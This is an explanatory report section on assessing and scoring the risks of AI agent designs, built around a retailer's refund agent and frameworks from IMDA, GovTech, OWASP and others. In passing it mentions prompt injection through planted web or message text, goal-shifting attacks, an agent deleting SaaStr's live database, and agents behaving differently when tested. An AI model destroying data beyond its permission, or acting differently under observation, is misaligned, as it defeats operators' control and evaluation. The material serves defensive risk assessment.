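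Systems with several agents can also fail without an attacker. IMDA warns that when agents share context, sensitive data is more likely to end up in a log or with a less secure agent. Agents may also interpret the same request differently or pursue conflicting goals. In one of IMDA's examples, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. A customer could then be promised a refund that is never paid, a failure that testing each agent alone would not reveal.

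Handovers also add ordinary errors. If each handover garbles a detail in 1% of cases, two handovers affect about 2% of cases, or eight of the retailer's 400 a day. A form with fixed fields prevents some of these errors, but the sender can still pick the wrong reason from the list.

For the refund agent, the model that reads customers' messages should have no tools and should pass on only the form. That division is worthwhile, but splitting the remaining work further would add handovers and little extra protection, since the agent has only six tools and code already checks each payment. A retailer whose agent also ordered stock and changed prices would have more reason to separate those jobs, because a customer's message should not be able to influence either.

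## Assessing a design by risk factors, tiers and registers

The retailer can assess its refund agent before anyone writes code, because the tools, limits and sources are already on paper. An assessment at this stage has five steps:

1. Describe the task and decide whether it needs an agent.
2. List the tools and their permissions, the step limit, the transaction limits and the knowledge sources.
3. Judge how much harm each failure could do and how likely it is.
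4. Change the design to reduce the largest risks, then judge it again.
5. Decide whether the organisation can accept the risk that remains.

The description has to be specific. "An agent that handles refunds" fits both the draft, which could lose $200,000 in a day, and the revised design, which could lose $30,000. Changes are also easiest now, when removing the database tool means deleting a line from a list. Removing it a year after launch could break whatever staff and other software rely on by then.

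### Whether the task needs an agent

IMDA notes that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better than an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests also considering whether the organisation could cut back or drop the task. For example, if kettles keep arriving cracked because the packaging is thin, a stronger box would prevent many of the refunds.

For the remaining requests, the retailer can go through its 50 sample cases and note what each decision depended on. Suppose code could decide 30 of them from the order record alone, 12 depend on a photo or the customer's description, and eight need a member of staff. A fixed workflow could handle the first 30 without a model and call a model once for each of the next 12, to judge the photo or description. Reid and colleagues would not count this system as an agent, because the model never plans a next step.

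The revised refund agent is already close to such a workflow. One model turns the customer's message into a form. If the customer filled in the form instead, an attacker could plant text only in the photo, but some customers would pick the wrong reason or give up.

According to IMDA, most agents that companies deploy combine fixed rules with some autonomy. Designers therefore usually have to decide how much of the task to leave to the model.

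### IMDA's ten factors

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026, lists five factors that affect the impact of a failure and five that affect its likelihood. Two of the likelihood factors, system complexity and the use of outside providers, are new in this version. Here are the factors applied to the refund agent.

| Factor | Draft design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
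| Tolerance for error | Low, since the agent pays out money | The same |
| Access to sensitive data | Every customer's record | The logged-in customer's orders |
| Access to external systems | Can send data to any email address | Payment system, courier and the customer's own address |
| Scope of actions | 30 tools, including one that can rewrite the database | Six tools, with staff approval for refunds above $100 |
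| Reversibility | Makes payments, sends emails and can delete records | Makes payments and sends emails, but cannot delete records |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | Plans up to 20 steps | Follows a fixed procedure of at most eight steps |
| Task complexity | Any refund request | Common refunds only |
| Exposure to external systems | Reads the web and customers' messages | Reads customers' messages but not the web |
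| Outside provider | Rents its model | The same |
| System complexity | One agent | One model that reads messages and a separate system that acts |

Seven factors improve, two stay the same and one gets worse. Separating the model that reads messages from the system that pays makes the design more complex, but the retailer accepts that because the separation keeps planted instructions away from the payment tool. IMDA does not weight the factors, so a team has to argue such trade-offs case by case.

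IMDA describes its list as non-exhaustive, and the list has no separate factor for the number of transactions or the condition of internal documents, both of which matter for the refund agent. An agent that pays 400 refunds a day would get the same description in the table as one that pays four. IMDA contrasts the web with an internal knowledge base that trusted teams maintain, but nobody maintains the retailer's internal staff wiki, so a team that relied on the list alone could rate the wiki as safe.

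The factors describe a design in general terms, but a team needs specific events to judge impact and likelihood, such as "the agent refunds the same kettle twice". IMDA recommends threat modelling, which includes taint tracing, to find events that an attacker could cause. For ordinary errors, the team can ask what would happen if the agent used each tool or source wrongly.

### How two companies turned factors into tiers

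Organisations with many tasks or agents cannot study each one from scratch, so some group them into tiers with set rules. IMDA's framework gives the example of Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that built an agent to handle its own staff's IT support requests. Before launch, the company scored every type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

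| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Acts once the user confirms, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, corrections to how data maps between them | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Live software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

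Dayos switched off its old ticketing system after 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. This is evidence that the scheme is workable, but the case study gives no error rates from which to judge its safety.

None of the three questions concerns how likely the agent is to make a mistake. That is sensible before launch, when nobody has measured the agent's error rate, but the scheme then depends heavily on judging correctly whether an action is reversible. Staff can reverse a password reset, but not what an impostor did with the account in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm the reset would not help, since the impostor would be confirming it. The scheme also needs a clear distinction between an "access request" in the first tier and a "change to permissions" in the third.

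The agent itself judges how complex each ticket is, so it could mistake a risky request for a simple one. Withholding the permissions that third-tier work requires would make that mistake far less dangerous.

Dayos's tiers do not transfer directly to refunds. Its first tier requires low severity and full reversibility, and a $48 payment is low in severity but not fully reversible. If the rule were applied strictly, staff would have to approve all 400 daily refunds. The retailer might instead put order-status questions in the first tier, create a separate tier for refunds up to $100 that pass the checks in code, and send larger refunds to staff.

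The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, sorts whole agents rather than tasks. It uses five levels of agency, based on factors such as the agent's permissions, the data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. Review increases with the level, from a light process for low levels to an AI impact assessment for middle levels and review by the company's system architects for higher levels, with testing where appropriate. For the highest levels, MSD also requires software that enforces its policies while the agent runs, and it is building this software before it allows that much autonomy.

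MSD has a separate rule for agents built into other companies' products: by default, they can act only within their vendor's product. MSD's reason is that vendors test their agents on their own platforms, while actions that cross between platforms may never have been thoroughly tested.

Sorting whole agents into risk levels helps a company decide which of its many projects need close review. But one powerful tool can put an otherwise harmless agent in a high level. A team in a hurry also has a reason to understate what its agent can do, so someone outside the team should check the level.

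A design can also stay in a low tier because the agent never makes the final decision. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them. They extract information, draft and check, and people approve the result. The agents cannot accept or reject a client, but they could still leak sensitive data because they read tax submissions.

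### GovTech's register of risks

A team that lists risks from scratch will probably miss some. Khoo and colleagues address this by centring their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework on a risk register, an organisation's standing list of what can go wrong with agents and which controls help.

Every entry in the register links a source of risk to a type of failure and a resulting hazard, such as a data breach. The source is a part of the agent, the design of the system or one of its capabilities. The agent can fail, an outsider can manipulate it, or a tool or resource can malfunction. For example, internet access (a capability) lets a malicious website plant instructions (manipulation), which can cause many kinds of harm. GovTech's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* distinguishes baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those that apply only to agents with a certain capability.

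The team scores the impact and likelihood of each applicable risk from 1 to 5. It keeps the risks that reach the organisation's minimum on both scales, then adopts the controls listed for them. Some controls are mandatory, others are standard but can be adapted, and the rest are best practice for high-risk systems. Khoo and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented agents.

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
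|---|---|---|
| Task | Searches the web and writes a report | Builds simple web apps and installs them in a test environment |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum likelihood | 4 | 3 |
| Risks that pass | 10 | 25 |

The Researcher's ten risks call for 17 controls. Vibe Coder needs many more, though the paper does not give a number.

The two examples use different thresholds, so we can't conclude that Vibe Coder is two and a half times as risky. The company behind Vibe Coder set a lower threshold because it is more cautious and wants to manage more risks directly. An appendix to the paper scores each of the Researcher's risks, and the lower threshold would not add any to that list. But the paper scores only one of Vibe Coder's risks, so we can't tell how many of the 25 would fall below the Researcher's higher threshold.

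The paper's counts are also inconsistent. The appendix register lists 46 risks, fewer than the 48 that supposedly apply to Vibe Coder. The appendix marks nine of the Researcher's risks as relevant, but only three are among the ten in the main text. The paper probably mixes two versions of the register. Its examples explain the method well, but the numbers are not measurements. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically.

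GovTech's *For AI Developers* applies the method to a fact-checking agent that colleagues had built. It scores all 35 risks for impact and likelihood, multiplies the two scores, and keeps the six risks whose product exceeds 9. The agent can only read from its databases, so the risk of deleting data scores 1 on both. The same risk scores 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood in Vibe Coder, which can change files. Whether an agent has write access therefore decides whether this risk needs controls.

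Both kinds of threshold can discard a severe but rare harm. In the draft refund agent, a corrupted customer database might score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood. That risk would fall below either minimum for likelihood, and the product of its scores, 5, would fall below the fact checker's threshold. A team should keep every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems.

A register can also miss new risks. Khoo and colleagues suggest including only risks that research or industry cases support, which keeps the list manageable but leaves out harms that nobody has reported yet. GovTech advises teams to look for other risks by imagining the worst that could happen if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) presents software that takes a description of an agent, finds the matching risks and writes the assessment report. The software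 saves work but depends on the team declaring every capability.

The register contains some controls that the refund agent's revised design already has, such as limiting official messages to fixed templates and letting the agent only propose payments while separate software makes them. Another control requires the user's explicit confirmation before any transaction. The user here is the customer, who wants the money, so confirmation would not protect the retailer. GovTech recommends a "comply or explain" approach, under which the retailer could skip that control and record why.

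### Accepting the risk that remains

After choosing controls for the fact checker, GovTech's team named three residual risks and a response to each. Planted text might still get past the filters, so the team monitors the agent's calls and outputs. False statements from early steps might carry into later ones, so users can report errors. The agent might also trust a poor source on a technical subject, so the team starts with small pilots in which experts check the answers.

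IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable. A useful record gives each risk in terms a manager can accept or reject. For the refund agent, it might list two risks: a faulty model update could cost $30,000 in a day and $90,000 over a long weekend, and a customer with a convincing fake photo can get up to $100 at a time.

The people who build the agent should not make this decision alone, since they have a stake in the launch. PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent that drafts internal reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for using the agent appropriately, a technology risk team advises on controls, and another team builds and monitors it. The retailer could have its finance director accept the possible losses, because they come out of the director's budget. If the director won't accept them, the team has to change the design again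 or abandon the project.

### What official bodies require

Most official publications on designing agents are advice. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes IMDA's framework as a best-practice guide. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies also wrote recommendations, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced as "joint guidance". The recommendations include modelling threats with an up-to-date list of known attacks, stating in policy who owns the risk, and starting with narrow access and widening it with experience.

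The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents among its planned subjects, but as of October 2026 NIST had posted no draft for either. The overlays cover ordinary AI systems; the title follows a September 2026 executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". In November, NIST (2026) published a draft that classifies attacks on agents. NIST intends it to inform later practice guides, and the public can comment until 18 December.

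Voluntary standards can become hard to avoid. The National Law Review expects NIST's wider work on agents to produce guidelines that become standard practice even though they have no legal force. The law firm Pillsbury says they could influence purchasing requirements, vendor checks and regulators' expectations. A retailer might then have to follow the guidelines to keep a large customer.

Banks face closer scrutiny. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has written a framework for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI and agents, including in payments and customer service. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers each system's defined purpose, permitted use and risk classification. Its method for assigning tiers is only illustrative, but examiners will probably question a bank that cannot explain how it classified an agent.

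The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers of systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, test the system, and judge the residual risk acceptable. They must repeat this throughout the system's life. These duties depend on the use, so an agent that ranks applicants would be covered once the duties take effect, but one that refunds kettles probably would not. Khoo and colleagues point out that the Act and NIST's older risk framework set out principles without examining specific technical measures. The retailer could not use either to work out how many tools to grant or where to set a payment limit.

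### When a change should reopen the assessment

A review done on paper describes the agent only as it is on the day of the review. The agent then changes as providers replace models, vendors update their tools, and staff ask for new features. The Australian Cyber Security Centre illustrates the danger with a hypothetical purchasing agent whose permissions the organisation checks only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.

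This objection applies more to judgements about likelihood than to limits on impact. Judgements about likelihood age quickly, because a new model may misread policies more or less often than the old one. But if the agent has no database tool and the payment software rejects automatic refunds above $100, those limits hold whichever model the retailer rents. A design that relies on such limits therefore needs fewer urgent reviews than one that relies on the model following policies.

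IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a review. It names technical changes, changes in the business or its environment, signs of worse performance, and new legal requirements. It also suggests matching the review to the change, from a light check for small prompt edits to an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. The retailer's list of triggers might look like this.

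| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording in the confirmation email | A quick check by a colleague |
| New model, or a new version of the same one | All tests and the likelihood scores |
| The courier's tool starts returning customers' notes | The taint trace |
| Refund limit rises from $100 to $300 | The worst-case loss and its approval |
| New tool that edits customers' addresses | The whole assessment |
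| The agent starts serving business customers | The whole assessment |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. IMDA counts prompt refinements as minor, but adding "keep loyal customers happy" to the refund agent's instructions could make it pay claims it used to reject. Any edit that could change who gets money should count as a larger change.

Small additions can also change an agent substantially without triggering a full review. If the retailer adds one harmless-looking tool a month, the agent will have 18 tools after a year. Reviewers should compare each proposal with the design that management last approved, not with last month's version, and repeat the whole assessment on a fixed date even if nothing seems to have changed.

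The retailer may not hear about changes others make. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises allowing only approved tools in approved versions. If the software blocks unknown versions, an update by the courier stops the tracking tool until someone has reviewed the new version. This causes delays, but without the block the retailer would discover the change through its effects. A review can also loosen restrictions. Dayos plans to reconsider its third tier as safeguards improve.

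### What only testing can show

Assessing a design on paper can show which failures are possible, but it gives little idea of how often they will happen or why. For example, in a trial that IMDA describes, Google and three Singapore agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. The testers gave it personal details that the application did not need, and in a significant number of cases the agent included them anyway. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything.

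Tests also show whether the software enforces the limits set on paper. SaaStr believed its test and live databases were separate until an agent deleted the live one. IMDA advises attempting forbidden actions before launch to confirm the system blocks them. The consultancy Knovel ran a similar test for the property developer City Developments Limited. It logged in to seven accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions across four subject areas to see whether the agent would reveal data the user was not allowed to see.

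The number of test cases determines how much an error-free result proves. If the refund agent handles all 50 sample cases correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. It would have to handle about 300 varied cases without an error to show that the rate is below 1%. Showing that the agent corrupts the database less than once in a million cases would take about three million, so removing the database tool is more practical.

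The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. This is one reason to introduce an agent gradually. GovTech first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It prepared further controls before extending access to other agencies.

The retailer could start by having staff approve every refund, which costs $160 a day. After a month it would have up to 12,000 decisions, enough to estimate an error rate of around 1% quite precisely, provided the staff check each one properly. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, since very few corrections or very quick approvals may mean they have stopped checking.

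## Scoring a design, and how far the scores can be trusted

A company with 200 agents needs a way to decide which designs to review first, and giving each design a single score makes them quick to sort. Several groups have proposed formulas that calculate such a score from a description of the agent. Most need no test results, so the retailer can try them on its refund agent at the design stage.

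### One formula in full

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for financial institutions, which already keep inventories of their predictive models and rank them by risk:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, the most harm a wrong or manipulated output could do, scored from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1. One that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without anyone's confirmation scores 10.

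A is autonomy, scored from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 3, a person reviews the day's log. At 4, the agent passes exceptions to a person but nobody reviews routine actions, and at 5 nobody reviews individual actions.

T adds up the weights of the agent's tools and stops at 20, however many tools there are.

| Kind of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads from an external service | 1 |
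| Writes, and someone can undo it | 2.5 |
| Writes, and nobody can undo it | 5 |

The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20, or 38. A score of 28.5 or more (75% of the maximum) puts an agent in Tier 1, the riskiest. A score from 15.2 (40%) up to 28.5 means Tier 2, and anything lower means Tier 3. A Tier 1 agent must pass simulated attacks before use, while a Tier 3 agent needs only a check of its outputs.

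The limit of 20 keeps a large number of harmless tools from inflating an agent's score. One of the paper's invented agents searches company documents with 60 read-only tools. If the formula simply added the tool weights to I × A, this agent would score 32, higher than the 29 for an agent that values collateral. Under the actual formula, the search agent scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3.

Tools can add at most 8 points, so they can't lift a low-impact agent out of Tier 3. The paper's abstract contains the stronger claim that the breadth of an agent's tools alone can never raise its tier. But tool points can matter near a tier boundary. Seven of the 17 agents in the paper's own inventory would drop a tier without them, including the collateral agent, which gets 3.2 of its 15.8 points from tools.

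### What the other scores count

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score one action at a time. A language model rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility, and a person can correct the ratings. The score is their weighted average, scaled to 100:

γ = 100 × (sum of weight × rating) / (sum of weights)

In their sample settings, the agent may go ahead by itself below 30, and a person decides from 60 upwards.

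*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) starts with a bill of materials, a structured list of what an agent can access, remember and change. It computes a score out of 100 from six inputs: the agent's autonomy, the risk of its most dangerous tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, lasting memory, and weak governance, such as missing logs or approvals.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act and how far a failure could spread. It is different from GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, the register-based method described earlier, which is also abbreviated ARC.

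For drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (*VITAL*, 2026) place an agent on a ten-step scale, from retrieving text to changing its own decision rules. They then multiply the step number by three factors: how hard the agent's actions are to reverse, how hard its reasoning is to inspect, and how much it could affect patients.

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, scores a single weakness instead of a whole design. It begins with the weakness's severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale from 0 to 10, and adds an uplift for the agent around it:

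uplift = (10 − severity) × (F / 10) × M

score = (severity + uplift) × mitigation factor

F is the sum of ten ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, tools and lasting memory. M depends on whether anyone has exploited the weakness, and is 0.97 if a working demonstration exists. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal. The weakness has a severity of only 2.1, but with F at 6.5 the uplift is 5.0 and the score is 7.1. In such cases OWASP advises restricting the agent, because fixing the weakness alone would barely lower the score.

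The table compares how the six scores treat the four design choices.

| Score | Tools | Steps | Transactions | Knowledge sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Number and severity, up to a limit | No | Only through impact | No |
| Satta Chiris and Mishra's AURA | Only through the action being rated | No | One at a time | No fixed input |
| Dutta and Moharir's AgentRiskBOM | Most dangerous tool only | Recorded but not scored | Only as a kind of tool | Sensitivity of the data, not its quality |
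| Liu and colleagues' TrustX | Authority and reach, not number | Whether actions form a chain | Authority to make them, not number or size | Sensitivity of the data, not its quality |
| Burugupalli and colleagues' VITAL | Only through the autonomy ladder | Whether the agent plans its own | Only through reversibility and consequences | No |
| OWASP | Breadth and privilege | No | No | No |

None of the six counts an agent's steps or the transactions it can make, and none has a fixed input for whether the agent's documents are correct. The second gap is surprising in VITAL, because experts whom Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed said that validating an agent depends on mature data. Their framework addresses this separately, through controls such as a list of approved sources.

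### Scoring the refund agent

The draft refund agent can rewrite the whole customer database without confirmation, so an assessor might give it an impact of 10 on Narayanan and Nagaraj's scale. Nobody reviews its actions, so its autonomy score is 5. The seven tools described earlier have a combined weight of 19.5, and each of the other 23 adds at least 0.5, so T reaches its limit of 20. The draft's total score is 38, the maximum.

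The revised design has six tools, with weights of 0.5 for order lookup, 0.5 for policy search, 1 for delivery tracking, 2.5 for handover, 5 for refunds and 5 for email. T is therefore 14.5. Staff see only refunds above $100 and other exceptions, so autonomy is 4. The agent can still pay out $30,000 a day, for which an impact of 6 seems fair:

R = 0.6 × (6 × 4) + 0.4 × 14.5 = 20.2

This puts the revised design in Tier 2. The next table applies each main change to the draft separately.

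| Design | I | A | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 10 | 5 | 20 | 38.0 |
| Draft without the database tool | 8 | 5 | 20 | 32.0 |
| Draft without the 23 other unneeded tools | 10 | 5 | 19.5 | 37.8 |
| Draft with capped refunds and staff approval above $100 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 32.0 |
| Draft with a fixed procedure of at most eight steps | 10 | 5 | 20 | 38.0 |
| Draft with the reviewed policy as its only source | 10 | 5 | 20 | 38.0 |
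| Revised design | 6 | 4 | 14.5 | 20.2 |

Removing the database tool and limiting refunds each lower the score by six points, more than any other change. Impact measures the worst possible harm, so the refund limits can't lower it while the agent can still destroy the database. In that case, they lower the score only because staff approve the larger refunds. Once the database tool is gone, the limits also reduce impact, as does restricting email to a template.

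The score falls when worst-case losses fall, but not in proportion. Removing the database tool prevents a loss of $1.2 million, and the refund limits cut the worst day's losses from $200,000 to $30,000, but each change lowers the score by six points.

The score matches expected losses badly. In the earlier made-up figures, ordinary wrong refunds cost the draft $480 a day, and the small chance of a corrupted database cost another $480. The outdated 60-day rule in the staff wiki could cost $1,200 a day, more than both together, but removing the wiki leaves the score at 38. Cutting the steps from 20 to eight also leaves the score unchanged, although it raised the chance of an error-free case from 82% to 92% in the simple model.

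### What the weights are based on

To validate a score, researchers would have to rate many agents before launch, record their losses for a year or so, and check whether the agents with high scores lost more. None of the six publications reports such a test. The closest is the insurance study by Xu and colleagues, which compared estimated with true risk, but only in a simulation.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also rely on a simulation. They scored 17 invented agents, then tested how a failure in one spreads to others and whether software can detect changes in an agent's reasoning. Neither test could show whether 0.6 is the right weight for impact and autonomy. They describe the limit of 20 as a choice made for the simulation, which a real organisation would need to calibrate.

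They are more cautious about another set of numbers. When an agent fails a test, every agent that depends on it gains 15 penalty points, plus 5 for each blocked agent it also depends on. The points show how serious the problem is, but software stops every dependent agent regardless of its points, because Narayanan and Nagaraj don't want penalties they chose themselves to decide which agents to stop. The same argument applies to the weights that set an agent's tier.

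Burugupalli and colleagues call their multipliers illustrative and chose values that would spread the results across categories. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer one sample case, an agent that fills in sign-up forms. OWASP calls its lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, provisional. With strong mitigation, even a weakness with the maximum score of 10 falls to 6.7, so it can never rank above "medium".

Without loss data, a team can at least check whether its conclusion depends on the weights. The revised refund agent scores 24 out of 50 (48%) for impact and autonomy, and 14.5 out of 20 (72.5%) for its tools. Both percentages are between the Tier 2 boundaries of 40% and 75%, so the agent is in Tier 2 however the formula weights the two parts.

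### Multiplying ranks

The numbers in most of these scores are only ranks. An autonomy score of 4 means less oversight than a score of 2, but nothing shows that it is twice as dangerous. By contrast, doubling the money at stake doubles the expected loss.

When risk scores are products of ranks, which agent scores higher can depend on how the scale is numbered. Suppose one agent has impact 9 and autonomy 2, and another has impact 4 and autonomy 5. Their products are 18 and 20, so the second looks riskier. If the same five autonomy levels were numbered 2 to 6 instead of 1 to 5, the products would be 27 and 24, and the first would look riskier.

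OWASP warns that the difference in harm between scores of 5 and 6 isn't the same as between 9 and 10. It therefore tells assessors not to average scores across findings, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are "critical". This is sensible, but the formula has the same problem, because it adds ten ranked ratings and multiplies the result.

Reading scores by category reduces false precision, but it makes small differences near a boundary more important. Burugupalli and colleagues rate an agent that analyses disease data at step 8 of their ladder. Its score is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25, or 10, the lowest score in their "high" category. They allow half-steps, so an assessor could choose 7.5 instead. The score would then be about 9.4, which is "moderate" and calls for less evidence.

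### Whether assessors and methods agree

Of the six, only Dutta and Moharir tested whether scores agree. They scored 13 open-source agents with their main formula and again with a second one that subtracts penalties and uses different weights. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. With only 13 agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

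The two formulas agreed on which of five labels to give only six of the 13 agents (46%). That is weak agreement, since the main formula put all but one of the agents under two labels. Both formulas also used the same descriptions of the agents, so the test does not show whether two people would describe an agent the same way.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their dimensions differently, and one of their own examples illustrates the problem. Under their rubric, an agent with full authority to execute transactions gets a 3 for authority, the top rating. They define a transaction agent by its ability to execute financial or commercial actions, yet they give their sample transaction agent a 1 for authority. This makes it medium risk, but a 3 would have made it high risk.

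Scores can also differ between methods because the methods define autonomy differently. Narayanan and Nagaraj measure autonomy by human review, so staff approval lowered the refund agent's score by six points and the fixed procedure did not change it. Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a safeguard to assess later, so approval would not lower their initial score. The fixed procedure would lower it, because they place an agent that plans its own route to a goal at step 8 and one that carries out pre-approved actions at step 7.

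The retailer can easily test agreement by having two people score both designs independently. If one rates the revised design's impact at 4 and the other at 9, the scores are 15.4 and 27.4. Both are in Tier 2, so the two assessors could still agree on what to do. An impact rating of 3 would lower the score to 13.0 and move the agent to Tier 3, where it would skip the simulated attacks. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the business owner set the impact score and require the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign it.

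### How an average can hide a dangerous permission

Suppose an action is rated 0.1 on nine equally weighted AURA dimensions and 1.0 on the tenth because it would destroy the customer database. The average is 0.19, which gives a score of 19, and the sample settings would let the agent go ahead. To catch such cases, Satta Chiris and Mishra also measure how unevenly the risk is spread, and they recommend reviewing the outliers when the average is low but the spread is high. But they don't say what counts as a high spread, and their sample approval rule uses only the average.

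A weighted sum can hide a dangerous permission too. If the retailer kept all 30 tools in the draft and had staff approve every action, autonomy would fall to 1:

R = 0.6 × (10 × 1) + 0.4 × 20 = 14.0

This version is in Tier 3 and scores below the revised design's 20.2, although it can still rewrite the whole database. One careless approval could cost $1.2 million, whereas the revised agent can't cause that loss even if nobody is watching. The result also depends on the chosen weights. If the two parts of the formula counted equally, this version would be in Tier 2.

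Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by classing an agent as high risk if any dimension scores 3. They argue that no number of low-risk features should offset one high-risk feature. They also calculate an average, which they say separates low from medium risk, but it never affects the result. An average of 1.5 requires at least one dimension to score 2 or more, and a single 2 already makes an agent medium risk.

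This rule separates designs poorly. Liu and colleagues rate four of seven types of agent as high risk and the other three as medium. Even a tool that only suggests code is medium risk. Both versions of the refund agent would be high risk because both use outside payment and courier systems, so the rating would not reflect the retailer's changes.

Burugupalli and colleagues combine a score with minimum risk categories. For example, they rate an agent that could directly affect patient care as at least "very high" risk, whatever its score. The retailer could adopt a similar rule and require the strictest review for any design that could cause a loss the company can't absorb. The version with 30 tools and staff approval would then need that review despite its score of 14.0, but the revised design would not.

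### Using scores to sort and compare

Dutta and Moharir describe their score as a "triage signal and change detector", meant to direct reviewers' attention and show when an agent has gained power. Like other defenders of such scores, they don't offer it as a forecast of losses. A rough score can serve both purposes even if its weights are somewhat wrong, and a company with 200 agents needs some way to decide which to review first.

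This reply addresses the lack of loss data better than the problem with ranks, because renumbering the autonomy scale changed the order of two agents. Sorting is safest when one design is no worse than another on every input. The revised refund agent has lower impact, autonomy and tool scores than the draft, so any formula that rises with all three will give it a lower score. When one design has more impact and another has more autonomy, the order depends on the weights, so reviewers should compare the two designs directly.

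The list of inputs is more useful than the total for comparing versions of a design. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their descriptions of agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified every one. This was easy because each change altered a recorded field, and the software would miss a change that nobody declared. But the software shows reviewers exactly which inputs changed, even when the total stays the same. For example, the draft refund agent already has the maximum score of 38, so ten more tools that can delete data would not raise its score.

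The retailer could therefore keep a one-page record for each version of its agent, with the score, its inputs, and four facts that the scores mostly leave out: the step limit, the largest refund, the daily total, and the owner and review date of each source. If someone raised the automatic refund limit from $100 to $300, the score might well stay at 20.2, but the record would show the change.
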